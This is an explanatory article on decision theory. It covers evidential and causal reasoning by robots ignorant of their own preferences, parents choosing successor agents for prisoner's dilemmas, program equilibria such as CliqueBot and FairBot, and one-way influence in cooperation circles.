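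His agents are robots with two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs about the world but has no information about the robot's preferences. The other part combines those beliefs with the robot's actual preferences to select an action. The first part can't observe the second at work, so the robot can learn about its preferences only from its actions, which blocks the tickle defence.

Some of the robots like smoking and some don't. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke, but leaves the others alone. The robots know all this but can't see the list. Their payoffs are:

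| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Robots also occasionally act at random, which keeps the conditional probabilities defined. Suppose there are equal numbers of each type. If all smoke-lovers smoked and other robots smoked only by accident, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence that a robot was on the list. A smoke-lover would compare −90 for smoking with about 0 for abstaining, and abstain. But if smoke-lovers also smoked only by accident, smoking would not be evidence that a robot was on the list, and they would all want to smoke.

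Demski concludes that the smoke-lovers will settle on smoking slightly more often than chance. A commenter calculated that, with equal numbers of each type, the smoke-lovers smoke at 1.5 times the accidental rate in equilibrium. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being on the list, compared with about 50% for one that abstains. A smoke-lover is indifferent because smoking and abstaining both score −50. A CDT smoke-lover assigns a 50% chance of destruction to both actions, so it smokes, which scores −40 compared with −50 for abstaining. The EDT smoke-lovers nearly always give up the 10 units from smoking, and the hunter still destroys them.

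Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help the robots, because a robot's preferences already influence its first choice. If only smoke-lovers would want to bind themselves to smoke, then making that commitment is as much bad news as smoking.

One commenter thought self-modification might still help the robots if each could build a CDT successor with access to the robot's true preferences, which the robot itself didn't know. If both types of robot built one, doing so would reveal nothing about a robot's type, and the smoke-lovers' successors would smoke. The commenter admitted that there were worse equilibria, including one where the other robots kept EDT and smoke-lovers switched to CDT only some of the time.

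The reply was that the good equilibrium doesn't exist either, because the robots that dislike smoking wouldn't go along with it. Such a robot evaluates outcomes by its own dislike of smoking, but as far as it knows, it may be a smoke-lover whose successor will smoke. With equal numbers of each type, and everyone else switching, these are the expected scores:

| | Builds a CDT successor | Remains an EDT agent |
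|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −45 | −50 |
| Other robot | −50.5 | −50 |

The other robots therefore keep EDT. Once they do, building a CDT successor marks a robot as a smoke-lover, which removes the smoke-lovers' reason to build one. A robot that dislikes smoking could write that dislike directly into its successor, but this choice would be evidence about its preferences. The reply suggested that this evidence would probably cancel any reason to switch to CDT. The first commenter agreed, and added that a robot which doesn't commit to a policy once and for all can't trust its future self.

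### Is the fault in EDT or in the robots?

A defender of EDT can say that these robots are badly designed. Demski agrees, but he thinks the design is a realistic extrapolation from the AI systems of the time and a fair model of how people can be ignorant of their own values. He leaves open whether the right response is to adopt CDT or to avoid building agents that don't know their own preferences.

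Another commenter found a more specific fault in the robots' expected utility calculation. When a smoke-lover considers smoking, it allows that it might be the other type of robot, but still counts the pleasure that only a smoke-lover would get. The commenter proposed that the robot use each type's payoffs only for the case where it is that type. Both types would then calculate the same scores and act the same way, so smoking would no longer be evidence of a robot's type. With equal numbers of each type, smoking would score 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining would score −50, so every robot would smoke. This avoids the false bad news without switching to CDT, but it also makes robots that dislike smoking smoke.

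The same commenter argued that this kind of ignorance can harm CDT agents as well. Suppose a smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking if the hunter will destroy it, −90 from smoking if it will survive, and 0 from abstaining. The other robots never want to smoke. A CDT smoke-lover that gives itself a 50% chance of being on the hunter's list scores smoking at −40, so it abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so smoking would mean it was on the list and would score about 10. It smokes and gets the better result. Someone else objected that abstaining is correct given what the robot knows, and that the EDT robot is relying on information about its preferences that leaks through its choice. Both examples involve the same leak, so it is hard to count one against EDT without counting the other in its favour.

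Nobody in the discussion found an uncontested case of this kind with a well-designed agent. One participant proposed a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The chance of success is 50%, but the agent can give up 10 to run a calculation that will change its estimate to either 1% or 99%. Calculating first has an expected value of 34.5, compared with −450 for attempting the mission without calculating. The participant thought an EDT agent might attempt the mission without calculating, because attempting it would be evidence that it had already calculated a 99% chance of success. But an EDT agent takes into account everything it knows, including that it hasn't run the calculation, so it would calculate first. The participant accepted that the example had failed, but still thought it gave a rough idea of how badly designed an agent has to be before EDT and CDT lead to different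 choices.

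## Two agents each choose a successor for a prisoner's dilemma

An EDT agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma itself will cooperate if its choice is strong enough evidence about the other player's choice. If a successor plays on its behalf, this evidence could come from the parent's choice of a successor or from the successor's later choice of a move. Finnveden constructs a case in which the successor's move is good evidence about the other side but the parent's choice is no evidence. He argues that the parent will then want a successor that defects.

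### A defector or an updateless successor

Alice and Bob are each about to deploy a successor. The two successors will then play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send $10 to the other side. Both parents have the same two options:

- a defector, which always keeps its dollar
- an updateless EDT agent, which uses its parent's prior to calculate the parent's expected utility given that it pays and given that it doesn't, and does whichever scores higher

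Alice follows EDT. She is almost certain that two updateless successors would make the same move, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy one. But she believes that her choice of successor is no evidence about which one Bob chooses, or about what any successor will do. Neither side will observe anything about the other's choices.

The updateless successor would pay. From its point of view, paying is close to conclusive evidence that Bob's updateless successor also pays, if he has deployed one. It calculates:

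- pay: −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4
- keep the dollar: about $0, because a defector sends nothing and an updateless successor would almost certainly keep its dollar too

Alice can foresee this. If Bob's beliefs mirror hers, she can also foresee that an updateless successor of his would pay. Her payoffs are therefore:

| | Bob deploys an updateless successor | Bob deploys a defector | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
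| Alice deploys an updateless successor | $9 | −$1 | $4 |
| Alice deploys a defector | $10 | $0 | $5 |

The defector leaves Alice $1 better off whatever Bob does, so she deploys it. She rejects a successor that shares her values and prior and would have calculated correctly from them.

The value of paying is $4 in both calculations, but the value of keeping the dollar differs. Alice's expected utility is about $0 given that her updateless successor *chooses* to keep it, because Bob's updateless successor would almost certainly have made the same choice. It is $5 given that she *deploys* a successor that keeps it, because deploying a defector gives her no evidence about Bob's side, and an updateless successor of his would still pay.

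The two choices also differ in d, the measure of acausal influence, which here is how much choosing to pay raises the probability that Bob's side pays. Paying is better than not paying by $10 × d − $1, so it is worthwhile when d is above 0.1. The updateless successor's choice to pay raises the probability from about 0 to 0.5, so its d is 0.5 and it expects to gain $4. The probability stays at 0.5 whichever successor Alice deploys, so her d is 0 and she expects to lose $1 by deploying one that pays.

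Alice doesn't need to be sure what the updateless successors would decide. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that both would pay and a 30% chance that both would keep their dollars, deploying an updateless successor is worth 0.7 × $4 = $2.80 to her, and deploying the defector is worth 0.7 × $5 = $3.50.

The case requires a reasonable chance that Bob will deploy an updateless successor. If Alice put that chance at 5%, her own updateless successor would expect to lose 50 cents by paying, so it would keep its dollar. Both kinds of successor would then behave the same way, and she would have no reason to prefer either.

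If Bob follows the same reasoning as Alice, both parents deploy defectors and get nothing, whereas two updateless successors would have earned them $9 each. The parents' choice of successors is itself a prisoner's dilemma, and Alice defects in it because she thinks her choice is independent of Bob's.

### What changes if the parents are correlated

Finnveden doesn't put numbers on a version in which the parents are correlated, but it is easy to extend his example. Replace the updateless successor with a simple machine that always pays, so there is no doubt about what either successor would do. Now let Alice's choice between this machine and the defector be evidence about Bob's choice, with d = 0.3. For instance, she might think there is a 65% chance that Bob deploys a paying machine if she does, and a 35% chance if she deploys a defector. By the EDT formula, her options score:

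- paying machine: 0.65 × $10 − $1 = $5.50
- defector: 0.35 × $10 = $3.50

The paying machine is better by $10 × 0.3 − $1 = $2. At d = 0.05, it would be worse by 50 cents.

This machine doesn't deliberate. Alice already knows that it will pay, so its payment is no evidence about what Bob's machine does. An EDT parent can therefore want its successor to cooperate even if the successors are completely uncorrelated. In Finnveden's own example, conversely, the successors are strongly correlated and the parent still wants hers to defect. If Alice could choose freely, she would compare her options like this:

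| Alice's influence on Bob's choice | Her successor's influence on Bob's successor | What Alice wants her successor to do | What it would do by its own EDT calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | keep the dollar | pay |
| 0.3 | 0 | pay | keep the dollar |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | pay | pay |
| 0 | 0 | keep the dollar | keep the dollar |

Alice's wishes always follow the first column. She has a reason to override the successor's judgment only when one column is above 0.1 and the other is below it.

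### How the parent's correlation carries over

The timing of events explains how a correlation between Alice and Bob can justify a payment by a machine that isn't correlated with anyone.

On Monday, Alice decides to deploy a machine that will pay Bob's side. The correlation is between this decision and Bob's decision whether to deploy a machine that will pay hers. On Tuesday, Alice's machine pays, and so does Bob's if he made the matching decision. Alice's decision on Monday included this payment, and if she had chosen a machine that wouldn't pay, she would have had less reason to expect Bob's to pay.

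By Tuesday, however, the payment no longer benefits Alice, because Bob has already deployed his machine and it will send the $10 or not regardless of what hers does. A successor that reconsidered on Tuesday, with no correlations of its own to Bob's side, would keep the dollar, just as Parfit's hitchhiker keeps the $1,000 once he has reached the city. Alice must therefore build her successor so that it is bound to send the dollar.

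Alice might try to get the benefit without giving up her dollar by adding an escape clause that lets her machine keep it. Bob's matching decision would be to add the same clause. If adding it is as strongly correlated with Bob's choice as deploying a defector is, she expects to save $1 and lose $3. This requires the correlation to extend to the details of the design. If Alice thought that Bob's choice of a paying machine was correlated with hers but that his use of escape clauses was not, then under EDT she should add the clause.

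A successor can also go wrong by acting on correlations that its creator doesn't share. In the earlier example with payments of $1 for $3, an unbound machine would pay Carol, whose choice is correlated with the machine's but not with Alice's, so on Monday Alice counts this as a loss of $1. A machine bound to pay Bob is worth 80 cents more to her than one that pays nobody. Binding the machine is therefore worth $1.80 more to her than leaving it unbound, provided that the choice by Bob that corresponds to leaving it unbound is also not to pay.

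One line of code would be enough to bind a successor for a single dilemma. A successor that will face situations Alice can't list in advance needs a more general rule. To apply that rule, it needs Alice's values, because she agreed to make sacrifices in order to promote them. It also needs to know, or be able to work out, who was correlated with her when she handed over. And it needs her prior, because d is a difference between probabilities that she assigned. On one view of EDT that Finnveden mentions, there is no objective correlation behind these probabilities, only what each agent believes. A successor that replaced Alice's prior with another could then get a different list of partners without either of them having made a mistake.

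None of this means that the successor should ignore new evidence. Finnveden distinguishes between two questions it could ask after learning something:

- Given this evidence, how much influence does my choice have on Bob's?
- Given this evidence, how much influence did my parent's choice of successor have on Bob's?

An ordinary EDT successor asks the first question, but Alice wants hers to ask the second. The successor she wants can therefore revise its estimate of her correlations, although in cases of one-way influence it matters who could influence Alice, as a later case will show. When it revises that estimate, it must not treat her choice of successor as known, because the calculation compares that choice with the alternative. Finnveden thinks an EDT parent would want a successor that decides whom to help in this way, but he isn't sure of the exact algorithm.

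### From one example to a general claim

After working through the example, Finnveden writes, "I suspect that this generalizes." He conjectures that an EDT agent would want its successor to cooperate based on the parent's correlations, not the successor's own. The example shows only that an EDT parent will sometimes reject an updateless successor that would have cooperated because of its own correlations.

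He also limits the claim to cases that satisfy his no-prediction assumption. Let *O* be anything Bob might observe, other than his own choice and events that follow from it. For any two actions X and Y open to Alice, the assumption requires that, according to her prior:

P(O | Alice does X) = P(O | Alice does Y)

In other words, Alice's action must not be correlated with anything Bob sees before he chooses, so he can't have observed her or seen an accurate prediction of what she will do. Newcomb's predictor, the researcher in Evidential Blackmail and Omega in counterfactual mugging all act on such predictions, so Finnveden's claim doesn't cover which successors an EDT agent would want in those problems.

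Within these limits, the argument for the claim is simple. An EDT parent scores each possible successor by the expected utility of deploying it, conditional on her own choice and not on the successor's. The successor's correlations can affect this score by changing what the successor does. They might also affect it by changing what others observe, but the no-prediction assumption rules that out. So if a payment would cost the parent something and her decision to arrange it is no evidence of any benefit, the successor's correlations can't make it worthwhile for her.

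This argument makes the conjecture plausible, but it isn't a general theory. Alice and Bob have identical options, so each of her actions obviously corresponds to the same action by Bob. If their options differed, or if there were many parties of different sizes, we would have to define which of Bob's decisions corresponds to Alice's. The argument also leaves the successor's algorithm unspecified.

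Nobody appears to have published a proof of the conjecture or a reply to it. A related forum post, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, suggests that son-of-EDT might emerge from a series of increasingly obscure self-modifications and so not be a clean decision theory in its own right. The post doesn't address whose correlations the successor would use. If Finnveden is right, that part of the successor's behaviour is predictable even if the rest is not.

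The other discussion, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), seems at first to contradict him. It studies when an agent's properties *tile*, meaning that an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This might suggest that an updateless Alice would be happy to deploy an updateless successor.

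The proofs need what Demski and colleagues call fairness assumptions, which express the idea that an agent's success should depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. One of these assumptions compares two ways in which an agent could end up taking a certain action later:

- it modifies itself now so that it will have to take the action
- it only appears to modify itself now, and later takes the action anyway

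The assumption is that an action has the same expected utility whether an agent forces its successor to take it or the successor chooses it. Finnveden's example, which Demski and colleagues don't discuss, seems to violate this assumption. If Alice forces her successor to keep the dollar, she expects $5. If she only pretends to force it and the updateless successor keeps the dollar by its own choice, she expects about $0, because that choice is evidence that Bob's updateless successor does the same.

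The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Alice. She has made no observations that would move her beliefs away from her prior, so even if she were updateless, she would still prefer the defector's $5 to the updateless successor's $4. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and expect any theorem of this kind to need some fairness assumption, since otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying as they are. Nobody is punishing Alice's successor for how it thinks, though. Its choice is evidence about a similar program if it chooses freely, but not if Alice forces the choice.

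### Can the successors be correlated if the parents are not?

The example may be incoherent. If the two updateless successors are so alike that one's move is almost conclusive evidence of the other's, it is unclear how the parents who deploy them could be completely uncorrelated.

This could easily happen if the parents buy their successors rather than modelling them on themselves. Alice and Bob might be very different customers of the same software company, which sells an updateless product and a defector. Alice studies the game before she buys, while Bob tosses a coin. This gives exactly the beliefs Finnveden assumes: Bob has a 50% chance of buying the updateless product, Alice's purchase is no evidence about the coin, and two copies of the product will reach the same answer to the same problem. Buying the updateless product would then cost Alice $1 and bring her nothing.

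The assumption is much less natural if Bob is thinking the matter through as well. Alice reaches her conclusion by noticing that the defector is $1 better whatever Bob does. If she thinks Bob may go through the same argument in the same way, her conclusion is evidence about his, and d is no longer 0. Imagine she gives a probability *w* to Bob reasoning as she does and making the same choice, and thinks that otherwise he tosses a coin. The chance that he buys the updateless product is then:

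- if she buys it: w + (1 − w)/2
- if she buys the defector: (1 − w)/2

The difference, d, is *w*. With $10 at stake for every $1, Alice should switch to the updateless product if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Bob is reasoning as she does.

The example is therefore coherent, but it only works if the parents choose in very different ways and their successors choose in almost the same way. Two EDT agents who both know Finnveden's argument, and know that the other knows it, probably won't meet this condition. Because these parents are themselves correlated, the conjecture implies that they should deploy successors that pay each other.

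### Successors that can read each other's programs

In the cases so far, neither successor knew anything about the other. If each can read the other's program before it moves, Alice has a reason, even if she is completely uncorrelated with Bob, to deploy a successor that cooperates. Finnveden notes that an updateless successor would then be a much better choice than a defector.

The ability to read programs doesn't help a machine that always pays, since Bob can deploy a defector against it and collect $10. Alice needs a machine whose behaviour depends on what it reads. The simplest example pays if the other program is identical to its own and otherwise keeps the dollar. Later writers call this program CliqueBot. With a 50% chance that Bob deploys CliqueBot and a 50% chance that he deploys a defector, Alice's payoffs are:

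| | Bob deploys CliqueBot | Bob deploys a defector | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice deploys CliqueBot | $9 | $0 | $4.50 |
| Alice deploys a defector | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When the successors couldn't see each other, deploying a defector gave Alice an expected $5, all from a successor of Bob's that would have paid anyway. CliqueBot recognises the defector and keeps its dollar. Alice's choice of program now causally affects what Bob's successor does, so a CDT parent would also deploy CliqueBot.

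*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave this idea its standard form. The players submit programs that can read one another, and the programs choose the moves. A set of programs is a *program equilibrium* if no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. If Alice replaces hers with any other program, the two texts no longer match and Bob's CliqueBot keeps its dollar, so she gets at most $0 instead of $9.

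The program is older than the term. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites work by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998) for it, as well as Tennenholtz's paper.

Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, and there are many others. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Letting programs read each other therefore makes cooperation possible without determining its terms. In Alice and Bob's game, the guaranteed minimum is $0, which either can secure by never paying. In one equilibrium, Alice's successor always pays while Bob's pays only 20% of the time. Alice expects 0.2 × $10 − $1 = $1 and Bob expects $10 − $0.20 = $9.80. Each program keeps its dollar if the other departs from this arrangement, so Alice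 can't improve on her $1 by submitting a different program.

CliqueBot also fails if the programs differ at all. If there were a hundred equally natural ways to write it and the parents chose among them independently, their machines would match only 1% of the time. Correlation between the parents would help, since Alice's choice of one version would be evidence that Bob had chosen the same one. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) considers the exact-copy equilibrium fragile and unlikely to arise, and proposes a program that responds to its opponent's behavior rather than its opponent's exact code.

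This program became known as the ε-grounded FairBot. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), it cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. When two of them meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but every level has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating. With ε = 5%, the chain lasts 20 levels on average. Cooperation at the last level leads to cooperation at every level above it, so both programs pay. Against a defector, the program pays 5% of the time and loses 5 cents on average. The defector gains 50 cents on average, compared with $9 for a parent that deploys the same program as Bob. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that differently written programs of this general sort can cooperate with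 each other in equilibrium.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) develops another approach, in which a successor looks for a mathematical proof that the other successor will pay it. It pays if it finds one and keeps its dollar if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no defector can exploit it, because it will never find a proof that a defector will pay.

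When two such successors meet, both pay. Each pays only if it can prove that the other will, which might seem to create an endless regress, but Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, avoids it. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both successors pay. If S were provable, both would find a proof and pay, so S would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can prove S. A real program can search only for proofs up to some maximum length, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) rederives a result by Critch and colleagues that two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

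All these programs rely on each successor being able to read or run the other's code. Successors might have much less information, such as a rough measure of how similar they are or the results of a few tests. Duclaux and colleagues give a condition under which partial information makes no difference. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can replace any program it might submit with one that looks the same to its opponent but makes whatever move the player chooses. If both players can do this, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither player randomises are exactly those that would be equilibria if the players chose their moves directly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

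For example, Bob's successor might be able to test Alice's on a list of practice games. The tests won't protect Bob if Alice can build a machine that pays in every practice game and keeps its dollar in the real one. Whatever Bob's successor does in response to the results, Alice gains $1 by substituting this machine for one that also pays in the real game, just as she did when the successors knew nothing about each other.

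The theorem uses the standard concept of equilibrium, which holds Bob's program fixed while Alice considers changing hers. A CDT parent evaluates changes this way, and so does an EDT parent whose choice is no evidence about Bob's. If Alice is an EDT agent whose choice is evidence about Bob's, her substituting a machine that secretly keeps its dollar is evidence that Bob has done the same. When d for that substitution is above 0.1, she deploys the machine that pays, even though Bob's successor could never detect the difference.

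## Three agents in a circle and whom their successors should help

If Alice, an EDT parent, wants her successor to use her correlations, she must also specify which ones, because she might influence one agent while a different agent influences her. The distinction made no difference in the dilemmas with Bob, who was the only agent Alice could help and the only one who could help her. Finnveden adds a third agent to separate the two relations and concludes that Alice's successor should help those who could influence Alice, even if she had no influence on them.

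### Paying the agent who can influence you

Alice, Bob and Carol each have two buttons. Each button costs $1 to press and sends $3 to one of the other two. By their own estimates, influence runs one way around a circle:

- Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob and none on Carol
- Bob has an influence of 0.5 on Carol and none on Alice
- Carol has an influence of 0.5 on Alice and none on Bob

Alice ends up $1 worse off if she pays Bob because his choice is correlated with hers. She would be paying the agent she can influence, and Bob's matching choice is to pay the agent he can influence, who is Carol. Alice would then have spent $1 on evidence that Carol will get $3, and she doesn't care about Carol's money.

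If she pays Carol instead, she is paying the agent who can influence her. Bob's matching choice is to pay the agent who can influence him, who is Alice. She expects to gain:

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Bob and Carol reason in the same way, so Alice pays Carol, Carol pays Bob and Bob pays Alice. The money goes around the circle in the opposite direction to the influence, and each of them ends up $2 better off than if nobody had paid. Alice pays Carol because doing so is evidence that Bob will pay Alice, even though it is no evidence about what Carol will do and Carol sends her nothing.

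This calculation matches the agents' choices by role, not by name. If Alice thought that her paying Carol corresponded to Bob's paying Carol, pressing either button would give her no evidence that Bob would pay her. Matching by role is reasonable here because the three face the same problem with the names changed, and their reasoning doesn't depend on the names.

Oesterheld had already argued in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that in this kind of cooperation, the agents Alice helps don't have to be the ones who help her. He also suggests, based on the two-agent dilemma, that helping agents is more important the more strongly one is correlated with them, but he leaves open whether this holds for larger groups. In the circle, this suggestion holds if "correlated" refers to other agents' influence on Alice, but not if it refers to her influence on them, because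 the agent she should help is the one she can't influence.

A successor built on this principle needs information that the successors in the two-agent cases did not need. Carol's influence on Alice is a difference between two of Carol's probabilities, so to decide whether Carol belongs on its list, Alice's successor must estimate what Carol believed about Alice, as well as what Alice believed about everyone else.

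### How influence can run one way

For influence to run only one way between Alice and Bob, they must assign different probabilities, either because they have observed different things or because they started from different priors. Suppose each chooses whether to pay, with paying written as 1 and not paying as 0. Alice's influence on Bob is the covariance of their choices divided by the variance of hers, and Bob's influence on Alice is the same covariance divided by the variance of his. If they share their probabilities and one of these figures is 0, the covariance must be 0, so the other figure is 0 too.

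Finnveden gives an example of the first kind. The three agents sit in a circle facing inwards, with Carol on Alice's right and Bob on her left. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right, but first finds out whether that person paid. To start, the organisers pick one agent at random and toss a coin to decide whether to tell that agent that the person on their right paid or didn't pay.

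Suppose all three initially thought their choices were fairly strongly correlated. By the time Alice chooses, she has seen good evidence of what Carol did, so her own choice gives her little further evidence about Carol. She has seen nothing of Bob's choice, so she still has influence on him, and he is the only person who can send her money. She should therefore pay Carol if her influence on Bob is above 0.1, however little influence she has on Carol.

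The influence isn't perfectly one-way, because Alice has a one in three chance of being the agent who got the random report. In a circle of a hundred agents, the chance would be one in a hundred. Also, if Alice sees that Carol paid and then keeps her own dollar, Bob will see the opposite of what Alice saw, which could weaken the correlation between them. Finnveden thinks Alice will probably pay regardless of what she sees, because her argument for paying is the same in both situations.

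This example breaks Finnveden's no-prediction assumption because Bob sees Alice's choice. Finnveden uses it only to show that reasonable agents can have one-way influence. In the case with two buttons, he stipulates the agents' beliefs.

Different priors could produce the same pattern, for instance if Alice and Bob use different rules of thumb to estimate correlations. Finnveden allows that rational agents' probabilities may have to satisfy constraints that usually make influence mutual.

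### Why the circle has to close

With only two agents, one-way influence gives neither a reason to pay. Suppose Alice can influence Bob but he can't influence her. Paying Alice would cost Bob $1 and be no evidence that she pays him, so he has no reason to do it. Alice can foresee this, so she can't treat her own payment as evidence that Bob will pay.

Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, derives a general condition for deals between two agents. (ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the proposal to help the values of distant agents who reason similarly.) Alice gains from a deal if her influence on Bob, multiplied by what he sends, is more than she pays. Bob gains if the corresponding product for him is more than he pays. If at least one of them can scale a contribution up or down, there is a deal that benefits both exactly when:

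d(B | A) × d(A | B) × (Alice's leverage) × (Bob's leverage) > 1

An agent's leverage is the amount the other agent receives for each dollar the agent spends. If either influence is 0, the product is 0 and no amount of leverage is enough.

Unequal influence is less of an obstacle. Suppose Alice's influence on Bob is 0.8, his influence on her is 0.2, and each dollar either of them spends sends $3. The product is 0.8 × 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.44, so a deal exists. It can't be an equal one, because if both paid $1, Bob would expect to lose 40 cents. But if Bob pays only 50 cents, to send $1.50, both expect to gain:

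- Alice: 0.8 × $1.50 − $1 = $0.20
- Bob: 0.2 × $3 − $0.50 = $0.10

The agent with more influence gives up more. Alice's greater influence makes Bob's choice matter more to her than her choice matters to him, which improves his bargaining position.

In the circle, Alice has a reason to pay only if Bob has one, Bob only if Carol has one, and Carol only if Alice has one. If Carol lost her influence on Alice, Carol would keep her dollar. Bob's payment would then no longer be evidence that Carol would pay him, so he would keep his dollar too, and Alice would have no reason to pay Carol.

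Oesterheld finds a similar structure when he asks who can help whom. In his donation circle, each of six people can either take $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody can repay the person who helps them, but each can treat their own choice as evidence about what that person does. The same reasoning works in a long line if people don't know their positions, because each probably has someone behind them who faces the same choice.

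If they do know their positions, the first person has nobody to receive money from and takes the $2. The second person foresees this and does the same, as does each person after that. This process can't start in an endless line with no first person, so Finnveden allows such a line as an alternative to a closed circle. In a finite line, people could still cooperate if they committed to it before learning their positions, or if they were updateless from the start.

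### Buttons that reveal who has influence

An influence of 0.5 may reflect uncertainty about whether there is any influence at all. Finnveden's next case gives each agent three more buttons, which cost $0.10 each to press:

- button a reveals whether Alice's influence on Bob is 1 or 0
- button b reveals whether Bob's influence on Carol is 1 or 0
- button c reveals whether Carol's influence on Alice is 1 or 0

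Everyone gives each of the three influences an independent 50% chance of being real. Before pressing anything, each agent commits to a policy that states which buttons to press and whom to pay after each possible result. Each agent is in effect a parent choosing instructions for a successor.

Alice could ignore the new buttons and always pay Carol. As before, this is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to her.

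She could also press a and pay Carol only if she turns out to have influence on Bob, which seems sensible because that influence is her only reason for paying Carol. She pays $0.10 for the button and $1 half the time, for an expected cost of $0.60. Bob's matching policy is to press b and pay Alice only if he has influence on Carol. Alice's choice of policy affects the probability of his payment only when a is true, and in those cases he pays only when b is also true. Both are true a quarter of the time, so she expects to receive 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 and to gain $0.15 overall.

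Under a third policy, Alice presses c and pays Carol only if Carol has influence on her. Her expected cost is again $0.60. Bob's matching policy is now to press a and pay Alice only if Alice has influence on him. Whenever she does, he will find that a is true and pay, so Alice expects to receive 0.5 × $3 = $1.50, for a net gain of $0.90.

| Alice's policy | Bob's matching policy | Alice's expected cost | What she expects to receive | Gain |
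|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay Carol | Always pay Alice | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay Carol only if Alice influences Bob | Pay Alice only if Bob influences Carol | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Pay Carol only if Carol influences Alice | Pay Alice only if Alice influences Bob | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

The amounts received are relative to a policy of never paying. Even if button a were free, using it would leave Alice with $0.25, less than she gets by always paying. Button c is worth pressing at any price below $0.50.

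The second policy does badly because Alice doesn't want Bob's help to depend on whether he can influence someone else. The third policy makes his help depend on whether she can influence him. She loses nothing by this, because her choice would not have made the payments it rules out any more likely. Alice doesn't need to find out whether she influences Bob, as long as Bob finds out.

Oesterheld similarly argues that an agent who cooperates on the basis of correlations can safely refuse to help those who never do so, because it won't be refused help when others follow the same rule. If its rule excludes anyone else, it risks being excluded itself when others adopt their own versions. Alice's second policy carries this risk, since Bob's version denies her help half the time.

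Finnveden also compares the case to a market, in which Alice's influence on Bob is like the value she places on Bob's goods. When traders learn more about how much they value things, goods can go to the people who want them most, which benefits the group. The information also changes how much each trader's own goods are worth. If the traders don't mind risk, this effect is neutral on average, so nobody would pay for information that did nothing else. When Alice presses c, she learns whether her help is worth anything to Carol, so she can stop sending help that has no value. When she presses a, she learns only how much she wants Bob's help, and Bob can use that information better than she can.

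Finnveden expects the result to extend to larger groups. If several agents might influence a parent, its successor should investigate which ones do and give them priority. Weaker evidence can be useful too. Suppose the three new buttons revealed only whether each influence was 0.8 or 0.2, again with equal chances. Paying Carol only when her influence was 0.8 would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 × $3 − $0.50 = $0.70 before the cost of the button, compared with $0.50 for always paying. If the two possible values were 0.6 and 0.4, the same policy would be worth only $0.40. Both values are above the threshold of a third, so Alice should pay in either case and not press the button.

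Finnveden calls this result "quite wild" and says he still feels puzzled by it. Taken literally, it could suggest that an agent should rely on its first guess about whom it can influence and never think about the question again. He doubts that this is quite right but thinks it is closer to the truth than he had expected.

### What the successor should ignore

A successor that investigates could, in principle, keep finding evidence that nobody had any influence on its parent. If learning tended to have this effect, other agents would foresee that the successor would stop helping them, and the arrangement would collapse. Finnveden proves that this won't happen for a large class of evidence.

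Let *x* and *y* be two of Carol's actions and *x′* Alice's counterpart of *x*. By Carol's own probabilities, her influence on Alice before the successor learns anything is:

d = p(x′ | x) − p(x′ | y)

Now suppose the successor can learn whether some statement *e* is true (T) or false (F). Each of the two terms is an average over the possible answers:

p(x′ | x) = p(T | x) × p(x′ | x, T) + p(F | x) × p(x′ | x, F)

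p(x′ | y) = p(T | y) × p(x′ | y, T) + p(F | y) × p(x′ | y, F)

By the no-prediction assumption, Carol's action isn't correlated with anything Alice's side observes, apart from Alice's own choice and what follows from it. So p(T | x) = p(T | y), and both are equal to p(T). The same is true for F. Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

d = p(T) × [p(x′ | x, T) − p(x′ | y, T)] + p(F) × [p(x′ | x, F) − p(x′ | y, F)]

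The first bracket is Carol's influence if *e* is true, and the second is her influence if *e* is false. Her initial influence is therefore the average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is. Button c satisfies this, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Such evidence can show in which circumstances Carol had more or less influence, but it doesn't reduce her influence on average.

The proof fails if *e* is Alice's own choice, because Carol's choice is evidence about Alice's and so the condition p(e | x) = p(e | y) doesn't hold. The probabilities p(x′ | x, e) and p(x′ | y, e) are both 1 if the successor takes it as given that Alice chose *x′*, and both 0 if it takes it as given that she chose something else. Either way, Carol's influence is 0, although it was 0.5 before.

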